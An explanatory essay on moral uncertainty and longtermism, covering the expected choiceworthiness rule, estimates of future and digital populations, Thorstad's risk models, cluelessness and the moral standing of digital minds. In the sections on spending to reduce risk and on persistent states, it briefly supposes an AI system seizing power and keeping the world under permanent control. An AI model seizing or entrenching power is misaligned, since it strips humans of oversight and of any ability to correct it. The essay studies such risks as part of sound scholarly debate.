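# Moral uncertainty and the expected value of distant future minds

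## Moral uncertainty, expected value and the argument about distant minds

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is true. A person can know every relevant fact about a choice and still be morally uncertain, because those facts don't settle what she owes to strangers, to animals or to people not yet born. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how such a person should act, and many answer by analogy with risk. On their view, she should consider how likely each moral theory is to be true and how much her choice would matter if it were, then pick the option that does best on average. Applied to the distant future, the same reasoning seems to favour the enormous number of minds that might one day exist over everyone alive now, even for a person who thinks it unlikely that those minds matter.

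MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, enough to protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she cannot tell whether it is permissible to eat out, and more data on malaria would not help her. Similarly, a government may know that a carbon tax would leave present people worse off and future people better off, but not know how to weigh one group against the other.

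Many real questions mix the two kinds of uncertainty. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, separates them in the case of animals. The extent to which animals feel pain is a question of fact, but someone who knew everything about their biology and psychology would still face the moral question of whether they deserve concern.

Catholic theologians argued over how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Interest revived towards the end of the twentieth century and grew after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). MacAskill and colleagues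 think nearly everyone should be at least moderately unsure about contentious questions, partly because thoughtful people disagree and partly because people are generally overconfident. In the research they cite, subjects who said they were 98 per cent sure of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

### The expected choiceworthiness rule

The calculation starts from credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. A person's credences in all the rival moral theories she takes seriously add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. The stakes on a theory are the difference in choiceworthiness between two options if that theory is true. The method needs theories that specify these differences at least roughly, so that it makes sense to call one difference twice as large as another.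 It does not need a natural zero, because adding 500 to every option's score on a theory leaves the differences unchanged.

The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is its average choiceworthiness over the theories T₁ to Tₙ, where each theory has weight in proportion to the person's credence in it:

EC(A) = P(T₁) × c₁(A) + P(T₂) × c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × cₙ(A)

Here P(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and c₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory, and so on for the other theories. Under the expected choiceworthiness rule, usually called Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), a person should choose the option with the highest total.

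Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money and is torn between two moral theories. On the first, which is impartial, the money should go wherever it does most for wellbeing, which Makins supposes is the charity Malaria Consortium. On the second, people have special obligations to their close relatives, and giving them the money would be slightly better. The winner thinks the second theory is more likely.

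| Option | Impartial theory (credence 0.4) | Family theory (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Malaria Consortium | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Give to family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The charity's total is 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. So the rule favours the charity, even though the winner thinks the impartial theory is probably false. This is because more is at stake on that theory, where the charity is ahead by 990, or 396 after multiplying by 0.4. On the family theory the relatives are ahead by only 20, or 12 after multiplying by 0.6. With these scores the family would get the money only if the winner's credence in the impartial theory fell below about 2 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and comparing them assumes that a point of choiceworthiness means the same in both columns.

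### The case for the rule

Philosophers long treated the rule as the default and said little in its favour. MacAskill and Ord (2018) noted this in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* before offering their own arguments for the rule. The case for it now rests mainly on two considerations.

One argument is that uncertainty seems to call for the same treatment whatever it is about. Makins points out that people are unsure about the weather, elections and financial markets, and nobody adopts a separate decision theory for each. Anyone who wants to treat moral propositions differently needs a reason. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, yet people can sensibly assign probabilities to them, so the necessity of moral truths does not make it senseless to talk of the "chance" that a moral theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit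 of π is a 7. Someone who has not worked out the digit should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and should pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

Their other example is harder to answer. Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person in the morally relevant sense, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, Sophie might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could order dinner, which seems absurd.

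This argument shows only that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way they treat uncertainty about facts. It supports the expected choiceworthiness rule only if maximising expected value is the right response to uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and say that if people ought to be averse to risk in ordinary decisions, they ought to be averse to moral risk in the same way.

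Second, the rule takes account of the stakes. A driver who thinks a crash unlikely still wears a seat belt, because a crash would be much worse than the small inconvenience of the belt. Makins applies this reasoning to eating meat. A person may believe that it is probably acceptable and still decline, since the possible wrong is severe and the gain is a slightly tastier meal. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, make the same point with a bicycle lock. A person's credence that a thief will take an unlocked bicycle on a given day is probably below 5 per cent, but locking it is still worth the trouble.

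Philosophers such as Weatherson, Harman and Hedden hold that a person's moral beliefs have no bearing on what she ought to do. Setting that view aside, the simplest rival to the expected-value rule is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely. This ignores the stakes, as a case in *Moral Uncertainty* shows. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and splitting it would leave each at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts exactly as much as human welfare. Giving either patient the whole vial therefore has an expected value of 50, and splitting it has an expected value of 73.5. Splitting is not the best option on either view, so someone who always follows a single theory would never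 choose it. But it is nearly the best on both, and each alternative risks a grave wrong.

The rival also depends on how finely one divides theories. Suppose a person gives 2 per cent credence to utilitarianism and 1 per cent to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits count for more when they go to the worse off. Utilitarianism is then her most likely single theory, even though she is 98 per cent sure that it is false.

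Critics of the rule say it demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries who fail to give away a large share of their income act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Few readers accept this, but most should grant it some credence, and critics object that the rule then obliges them to give. MacAskill and colleagues reply with arithmetic they admit is rough. They use intuitions about paying $3,200 to improve a drowning child's chances to estimate that the stakes are between ten and a hundred times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. On those figures, a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view is enough to favour giving, and a credence below 0.01 is too low. The answer depends on the credence because the ratio of the stakes is fairly modest, whereas a ratio that grew with the number of beings affected would have no such upper limit.

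### The argument about distant minds

Whether numbers raise the stakes in that way depends on one's theory of value. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so each additional happy life makes the outcome better, whenever it is lived. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do matters, and creating extra happy people adds nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view is that we favour making people happy and are neutral about making happy people. Greaves and Ord distinguish two versions of it. Presentism excludes everyone who does not yet exist when the decision is made. Necessitarianism counts only those people, present or future, who will exist whichever option one chooses.

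The total view and its rivals are theories about which outcomes are better, not about whether a person must always bring about the best one. Someone who believes that rights or duties limit the pursuit of good outcomes can still hold one of these theories. But when the number of possible future people is large, the total view and a person-affecting view can imply enormously different stakes.

The argument for giving priority to distant minds runs as follows.

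1. The expected number of future minds is vast, and our choices can affect whether they come to exist and how they fare.
2. These minds may well matter morally, including those that are neither human nor biological.
3. A morally uncertain person should give some credence to theories, such as the total view, on which value keeps growing with the number of minds that live well.
4. The size of the stakes on one moral theory can be compared with the size of the stakes on another.
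5. Expected value should guide our choices, however small the probabilities that enter into it.

Therefore, when a choice could affect the distant future, the best option is the one that does the most for the minds that may exist then. Benefits to people alive now rarely change which option is best.

The conclusion is close to strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In their main calculation, they provisionally assume the total view, and they then examine how much depends on that assumption. The argument above includes doubt about the total view from the start and requires only some credence in it.

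Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. Greaves and MacAskill use the word "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so their count of future humans already includes digital minds, possible artificial minds that run on computers and could matter morally for their own sake. It helps to keep the premises separate because there could be many future minds without many of them mattering morally. Like Sophie's question about chickens, Premise 2 combines a non-moral question, whether a computer could have experiences at all, with a moral one, whether experiences are what gives a being moral standing.

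A calculation with invented figures shows how the premises combine. Suppose a foundation can either save 1,000 people alive today with certainty or fund work that raises the chance of a flourishing distant future by one in a trillion. That future would contain 10²⁰ good lives, all digital.

- The second option adds 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁸ lives in expectation (premise 1).
- The foundation's director has a credence of 0.1 that digital minds matter as much as people do, and otherwise thinks they do not matter at all. That leaves 10⁷ (premise 2).
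- She has a credence of 0.01 in the total view and gives the rest to presentism, on which these lives add nothing. That leaves 10⁵ (premise 3).
- Both theories favour saving the 1,000, and she counts a life saved today as worth the same on either theory, and the same as one additional future life on the total view (premise 4).
- She takes the one-in-a-trillion figure at face value and multiplies it through like any other (premise 5).

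The distant option has a hundred times the expected value of the other, 100,000 against 1,000, although the director is 99 per cent sure that the total view is false and 90 per cent sure that digital minds do not matter. If her credence in the total view were a hundred times smaller, the two options would tie. If the possible future were then a million times larger, the distant option would have a million times the expected value of the other.

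Each premise can be doubted separately. An economist might accept everything about value and doubt that anyone today can predictably influence events a million years away. A biologist might expect the future to be full of computers and doubt that any of them will feel anything. Someone who fully accepts the total view can still refuse to stake 1,000 lives on one chance in a trillion. Doubts about the first three premises make the numbers in the calculation smaller, and the question is how small they must be to defeat the argument. Premises 4 and 5 concern the calculation itself. If the stakes on different theories have no common measure, the director cannot add them up, and if sufficiently tiny probabilities deserve no weight, she should not have continued past the first line of the calculation.

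## How many future minds there might be, and whether we can affect them

The argument's first premise is that the expected number of future minds is vast and that people alive now can affect whether those minds exist and how they fare. Greaves and MacAskill defend both parts. Their case for strong longtermism circulated as a working paper in 2021, and a version now appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

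"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that in the most important decisions people face, such as how a society or a donor spends money and which career a graduate chooses, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Any such option also does much more good in the far future, which begins about a century from now, than in the near future. To make the case about money, Greaves and MacAskill look for a way to spend it whose expected far-future benefits greatly exceed the largest benefits it can buy in the next century. Their benchmark is bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They leave out any effects the nets have on later centuries, as well as charities for farm animals, which would require comparing welfare between species.

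The expected number of lives saved by spending $100 on reducing extinction risk is the expected number of future lives multiplied by the amount that $100 lowers the chance of extinction. Nobody has a good estimate of either the first number, which is enormous, or the second, which is tiny.

### Counting future lives

Evidence from the past supports very different guesses about how long humanity will last. Our species has survived natural hazards for over 200,000 years, which suggests that it would last at least another 87,000 years on average if those hazards were the only threat. Typical mammal species last between half a million and six million years. But humans can protect themselves in ways that other mammals cannot, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, a limit that would no longer apply if people settled space.

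Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, quantifies such possibilities in "human-life-equivalents". For comparison, about 100 billion people (10¹¹) have lived so far. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from his work.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
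| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Digital life raises the totals because digital minds could survive long journeys, live in places that would kill an animal, and perhaps get more conscious life out of the same energy. It multiplies the number of lives by ten thousand on Earth and by a billion across the Milky Way.

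The argument uses the expected number of lives, which is an average weighted by probability. Large possibilities dominate this average. Suppose a person expects 10 billion lives per century for a million years, a total of 10¹⁴. If she comes to believe there is a 50 per cent chance of no future, her average falls only by half. If she instead gives 1 per cent credence to a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, her average rises about a hundredfold. Similarly, in Newberry's scenarios, a credence of 0.01 per cent in the biological settlement of the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average, and a credence of one in a trillion in the digital version adds 10³³. How she divides the rest of her credence among the four smaller scenarios hardly matters, because even certainty in the largest would add only 10³⁰.

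In an extreme case, the forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²³ lives, Newberry's figure for a very conservative reader, and 10⁵⁴, his figure for a universe whose reachable resources all support digital people. The average is 1.4 × 10⁵², about one seventieth of the maximum, although half the probability lies below roughly 3 × 10³⁸. An average of this kind depends almost entirely on the upper limit chosen.

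Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future lives so that their case does not depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as the minimum on any reasonable view. A credence of one in a thousand in the biological settlement of the Solar System is enough to produce it. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, requires a credence of only one in a billion in the same scenario. For their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, they give no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

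### Digital minds before 2050

Most of the lives in Newberry's larger scenarios lie millions of years away. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many digital minds there will be over the next few decades. Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. An observer can check for these traits, but a system might have them without feeling anything, so Shiller is counting candidates for moral concern and leaves open how many of them matter morally.

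He used two methods. In the first, based on demand, he took a range of uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, robot pets and office workers, and estimated when a viable product for each would arrive, how many customers it could have and how quickly they would adopt it. In the second, based on supply, he projected the total power of the world's AI chips, assumed that a small share would go to digital minds, and converted that share into a number of minds, using the small language model Llama 2 7B as the yardstick. Digital minds get 0.01 per cent of computing power in the moderate version and 0.1 per cent in the optimistic version, which also assumes faster growth.

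| Estimate | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, median | 4.8 million | 253 million | 874 million |
| Demand, 97.5th percentile | 2.3 billion | 20 billion | 63 billion |
| Supply, moderate | 44 million | 532 million | 2.2 billion |
| Supply, optimistic | 508 million | 13.8 billion | 249 billion |

The ranges are wide, and every entry depends on guesses about products that do not yet exist. Shiller thinks the numbers will be limited more by how comfortable consumers are with person-like machines than by a shortage of chips.

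In the median future, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. The human population limits their number, because each person has time for only so many friends. The mean depends more on unlikely futures with extremely high numbers of digital minds. Most of those minds take part in simulations or replace office workers, so their number isn't tied to the human population. Someone planning for the most likely outcome should therefore think mainly about companions, but simulations and automated labour should be the main concern when maximising expected value.

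A headcount also leaves out large differences in how much each mind is active. A virtual friend in Shiller's model runs for six hours a week. If people are awake for sixteen hours a day, a billion such friends would be active for as many hours as about 54 million people. When Shiller weights the minds by hours of use and by how fully they show the five traits, virtual friends and robot pets dominate the median, while employees and researchers dominate the mean.

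Even his optimistic supply figure for 2050, 284 billion, is about 350 times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which excludes digital minds. The astronomical totals come from long time spans and expansion into space.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill calculate the effect of spending to reduce three risks. The table gives the fall in risk per $100, the expected lives saved on each of their three estimates, and the future population at which the spending would do as much good as bed nets (0.025 divided by the fall in risk).

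| Purpose of spending | Fall in risk per $100 | Lives saved, main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) | Break-even population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Preventing pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Making advanced AI safer | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

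The asteroid figures have the best evidence behind them. Astronomers estimate a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction, that advance warning would cut that risk by a twentieth, and that finding every remaining asteroid of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion. NASA's earlier Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 of that lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, more than a thousand times as much as the same sum would now.

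The pandemic row uses published estimates of the chance that a pandemic will cause extinction within a century, which range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill average the two lowest to get about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk by 1 per cent of its size. On the restricted estimate, this spending does roughly as much good per dollar as bed nets.

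For AI, they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence. Surveys of experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI between 1 and 10 per cent. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or something that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.) They assume a chance of only 0.1 per cent over the century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. On these assumptions, the spending lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000.

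The break-even population for AI is 25 billion lives, which humanity would reach in two and a half centuries at Newberry's rate for the Earth. This part of the case therefore doesn't depend on digital minds. Even if no computer ever feels anything and nobody ever leaves the Earth, the estimate is 100 lives per $100, four thousand times the figure for bed nets. This assumes that a billion dollars reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the money buys less than a four-thousandth of that reduction, bed nets save more lives per dollar on the restricted estimate.

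All these costs and risks are assumptions from 2021, and a decision today would need updated ones. Greaves and MacAskill stress that their conclusion depends on long-term projects being neglected. At the time, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already devoted a tenth of its output to the best long-term projects.

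The AI case also differs from the other two in that there may still be an enormous population after an AI system seizes power or a dictator uses one to make a regime permanent. Preventing this would make future lives better even if it did not add to their number, so the benefit does not depend on the total view's claim that it is a loss if happy people never exist. Presentism and necessitarianism still give it no weight, because the people in the better future would mostly be different individuals from those in the worse one. Other person-affecting views, which match the members of one population with the members of the other and compare how well off they are, tend to agree with the total view here.

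### Whether the effects would last

Reducing risk this century matters to the distant future only if the effects persist. The expected difference between any two actions might instead shrink so fast over time that their near-term effects determine which is better, a possibility Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has pressed a similar worry, which he calls the epistemic challenge to longtermism. The further ahead we look, the less we can predict about what our actions will change.

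The share of an action's expected value that lies in the far future depends on how quickly later events erase the difference it made. If the chance of erasure is 1 per cent each year, the difference lasts 100 years on average, and with a constant population about 63 per cent of its expected value falls within the first century. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the difference lasts a million years on average and nearly all its expected value lies in the far future. A growing population adds value to later years, but a constant yearly chance of erasure eventually outpaces this growth, because the speed of light limits a civilisation spreading through space to a volume that grows with the cube of time.

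Greaves and MacAskill accept the hypothesis for some decisions but reject it for how a society spends its money. Their counterexamples involve persistent states, which tend to continue once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. A world under the permanent control of an AI system might be another, because software can copy itself and does not age. If an action changes the chance of entering a better state rather than a worse one, its expected effects last as long as the states do. This reasoning covers only a few choices, so Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind.

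Survival also has to last, and David Thorstad questions whether it would in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who prioritize reducing existential risk also think the risk is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues that the higher the risk, the less there may be to gain from reducing it.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

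v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999. If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything we can expect to follow it. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

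The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth the same as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, and eliminating this century's risk is worth as much as one century.

Applied to Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the model greatly weakens two of their three examples. With 10 billion lives per century and a 20 per cent risk, the expected number of future lives if we survive this century is 50 billion, compared with their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. This is far below the break-even populations for asteroids and pandemics, but twice the break-even population for AI, so $100 would save 0.05 lives if spent on AI and 0.025 if spent on bed nets. If AI accounted for the whole 20 per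 cent and $1 billion still prevented one catastrophe in a hundred, f would be 0.01 and $100 would save ten lives. Neither estimate for AI is astronomical, and both rest on the same guess about what the money can achieve.

Thorstad considers several changes that make the model more favourable. One is to let the value of a century grow over time. If value grows in proportion to time and the risk per century is 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is worth v/2, where v is now the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v. With a risk of only 0.2 per cent, the two figures are 50v and almost 50,000v, so growth helps most when the risk is already low. Another change is to assume that we can reduce the risk in every future century at once. Even then, with constant value and a 20 per cent risk, a 10 per cent cut is worth only five-ninths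 of a century's value.

The more promising reply is that the risk may later fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", after which the survivors are fairly safe. The next table gives Thorstad's results for the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, if the risk stays at 20 per cent for a given number of centuries and then drops. The unit is the value of one century.

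| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect both. If new technology made the world dangerous, more advanced technology might make it more so. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail in their accounts of how this would reduce the risk that much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear extinction mostly blame technology. The model also assumes that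 societies spend the best possible amount on safety, though each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period.

His critics answer that they do not need to show that the risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post, argues that the expected value of reducing the risk stays small only if the chance of a nearly safe future is close to zero. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent per century for ever, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after two centuries. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 160 centuries in expectation. If she were certain that the risk would stay constant, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century.

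Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk has a similar but milder effect. The post *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent used by the economist Nicholas Stern, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, suggested is at least ten times too high. The two rates imply risks of roughly 10 and 1 per cent per century, and so expected futures of about 10 and 100 centuries. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect about 55 centuries, much more than if she averaged the risks first. The post also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be almost certain either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they will not.

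The arithmetic in these replies seems right. Thorstad's model shows that a vast future is not enough, because we also have to give some credence to a future that is both vast and safe. But in the example, the person's average of 160 centuries comes almost entirely from a possibility that she considers 99 per cent likely to be false. Newberry's average is similar in this respect, and anyone who refuses to act on small probabilities of enormous value will object to both.

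### Cluelessness and imprecise credences

Every calculation so far relies on a donor being able to estimate the probability that her money will help. Philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that she can, for several reasons.

Small choices have large and unpredictable consequences. If someone goes shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, she may delay a stranger by a minute, and so change which child the stranger later conceives and who that child's descendants are. Greaves and MacAskill accept that such effects probably outweigh the foreseeable ones. But the shopper has no more reason to expect good or bad unforeseeable effects from one day than from the other, so these effects cancel when she calculates expected value. Greaves and MacAskill say AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and it would be too pessimistic to claim that the research is as likely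 to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer.

Their reply works less well when there are real considerations on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, which Greaves has called complex cluelessness. A donor may then choose a probability simply because she needs one, and her conclusion may reflect little more than that choice. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this complaint, but they think reasonable numbers still support their view. To get the opposite result, they combine the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives with an AI risk of only 0.001 per cent, and suppose that $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk. Spending on AI then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do, but they consider this set of beliefs unreasonable. A sceptic doesn't need assumptions this extreme, however. On the restricted estimate, dividing both of their original AI assumptions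 by about 63 makes AI spending save only as many lives per dollar as bed nets.

Perhaps a donor with so little evidence should not have a precise credence. On one account of imprecise credences, a set of probability and value functions represents her opinions, and one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every member of the set. Suppose her set includes Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 as well as the sceptical figures above. On the restricted estimate, the AI option then saves between 0.001 and 100 lives per $100. Bed nets save 0.025, which is within that range, so neither option is better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable set would contain the lowest figure, though they say they are less sure of this than of the same claim about precise credences.

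In this case, a larger future would decide the question. On the main estimate, even the lowest figure is ten million lives per $100. So the argument can still hold when people disagree about the size of a benefit, as long as they all agree that it is a benefit.

Some people dislike unknown probabilities as such. They would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and they have the same preference when betting on black. Such people might prefer funding bed nets, whose effects researchers have measured, to preparing for pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill consider this attitude irrational, but they also argue that it would not justify the preference for bed nets. An altruist should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, and an action with uncertain effects can reduce that uncertainty. If she already stands to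 win $100 when a ball from the unknown urn is red, adding a bet on black for the same draw makes her certain to win, even though the second bet alone has unknown odds. Similarly, the risk of extinction is already highly uncertain, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more so.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A donor can also be unaware of possibilities that would change her mind. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wants to benefit the distant future. She might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, but the benefits of hastening the scientific revolution would never have occurred to her. People today know from examples like this that they are probably missing something just as important.

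Greaves and MacAskill think ordinary expected value still works when the donor is unaware of some relevant considerations. Every model leaves out detail, and missing a relevant distinction is much like missing any other piece of information. For possibilities she has not imagined, the donor can include a catch-all ("everything I haven't thought of") and give it a probability and a value. There may also be better options that nobody has considered, but their argument requires only one option that is good enough.

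Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) thinks this is inadequate because it does not tell the donor what value to give the catch-all. Zero would be the natural choice if the unknown good and bad effects were symmetrical, as they were for the shopper, but the donor cannot assume this because the considerations people have noticed are not a random sample of those that exist. She may have some reason to think that unforeseen harms outweigh unforeseen benefits and some reason to think the opposite, with no principled way to combine them. DiGiovanni concludes that the value of the catch-all is severely imprecise, ranging from large losses to large gains.

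An attempt to prevent extinction could raise the risk instead, or it could succeed and preserve a future that is bad on balance. Thorstad describes a case of the first problem from the literature, in which some of those most worried about extinction oppose research into deflecting asteroids because the same technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth. Whether the future is bad on balance depends partly on whether digital minds come to exist in large numbers and how their owners treat them. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure of its options could fund research, or save its money until it knows more. This helps only if the people who later use the knowledge or the money do more good than harm with it, which is also uncertain.

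Suppose the effects a donor has thought of are worth 100,000 lives in expectation, and that everything else could reasonably be worth anything from minus a million lives to plus a million. The total then lies between minus 900,000 and 1.1 million, so she cannot say whether her gift does more good than harm. Discovering a further benefit of 10,000 lives would not settle the question.

Greaves and MacAskill say that their figures are reasonable after allowing for unawareness. This may be true, but the figures are not evidence for it, because they cover only effects that people have already thought of. DiGiovanni's argument assumes that the range for the catch-all is wide enough that the total could be negative. A donor could narrow that range with good evidence that similar projects have usually turned out well, but nobody has such evidence for projects that aim at effects millions of years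 away.

The argument from unawareness doesn't favor bed nets if all consequences count equally, because a child who survives malaria will also affect the distant future in ways that are just as hard to foresee. To prefer the nets on these grounds, the donor has to give less weight to effects she can't foresee, or care especially about people she can identify as the ones she helps. She also can't answer the argument by pointing to the size of the future, although she could when only the size of the benefit was in dispute. If there will be a thousand times as many minds, the benefit she foresees may be a thousand times larger, but so may the harm she doesn't foresee.

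## Whether digital and other non-human minds matter, and how much

The foundation director's credence of 0.1 that digital minds matter as much as people do covers four unknowns. A digital mind may or may not have moral standing, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Its capacity for welfare may be far greater or far smaller than a human's. Its life may be good or bad on balance. Moral theories also disagree about how much its welfare counts.

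Each unknown mixes questions of fact with questions of value.

| Unknown | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Moral standing | Does the being feel anything, and does any of it feel good or bad? | Does standing require feelings, or is having goals enough? |
| Welfare capacity | How intense are its experiences, and how many fit into a year? | Does welfare consist of pleasure, satisfied desires, or goods such as friendship and knowledge? |
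| Balance of good and bad | How will its makers and users treat it? | How much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering? |
| Weight in a moral theory | Will the being exist whatever we choose? | Does adding a happy life make the world better, and does equal welfare count equally whoever has it? |

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Whether a digital mind is conscious may be a question of fact that no experiment can settle. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out in *Digital Minds* that some theories of consciousness imply that no computer could be conscious, others imply that one could, and many imply neither. They add that a digital mind might be conscious without any of its experiences feeling good or bad. On the view most associated with Peter Singer, nothing could benefit or harm such a mind. Other philosophers think that some kinds of agency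 give a being interests even if it feels nothing. The probability that a machine has moral standing could therefore be lower or higher than the probability that it is conscious.

### How much each doubt changes the total

In Newberry's scenarios, digital life raises the number of future lives on Earth from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. Suppose that 10¹⁴ of these lives are biological and the rest digital, that all of them go well, and that equal welfare counts equally. Let p be the probability that digital minds have moral standing, and w the welfare of a digital life relative to a human one if they do. Digital lives then account for half of the expected value when p × w is 10⁻⁴, for example when p and w are both 1 per cent. Their share rises to 99 per cent if both are 10 per cent, and falls to about 1 per cent if both are 0.1 per cent.

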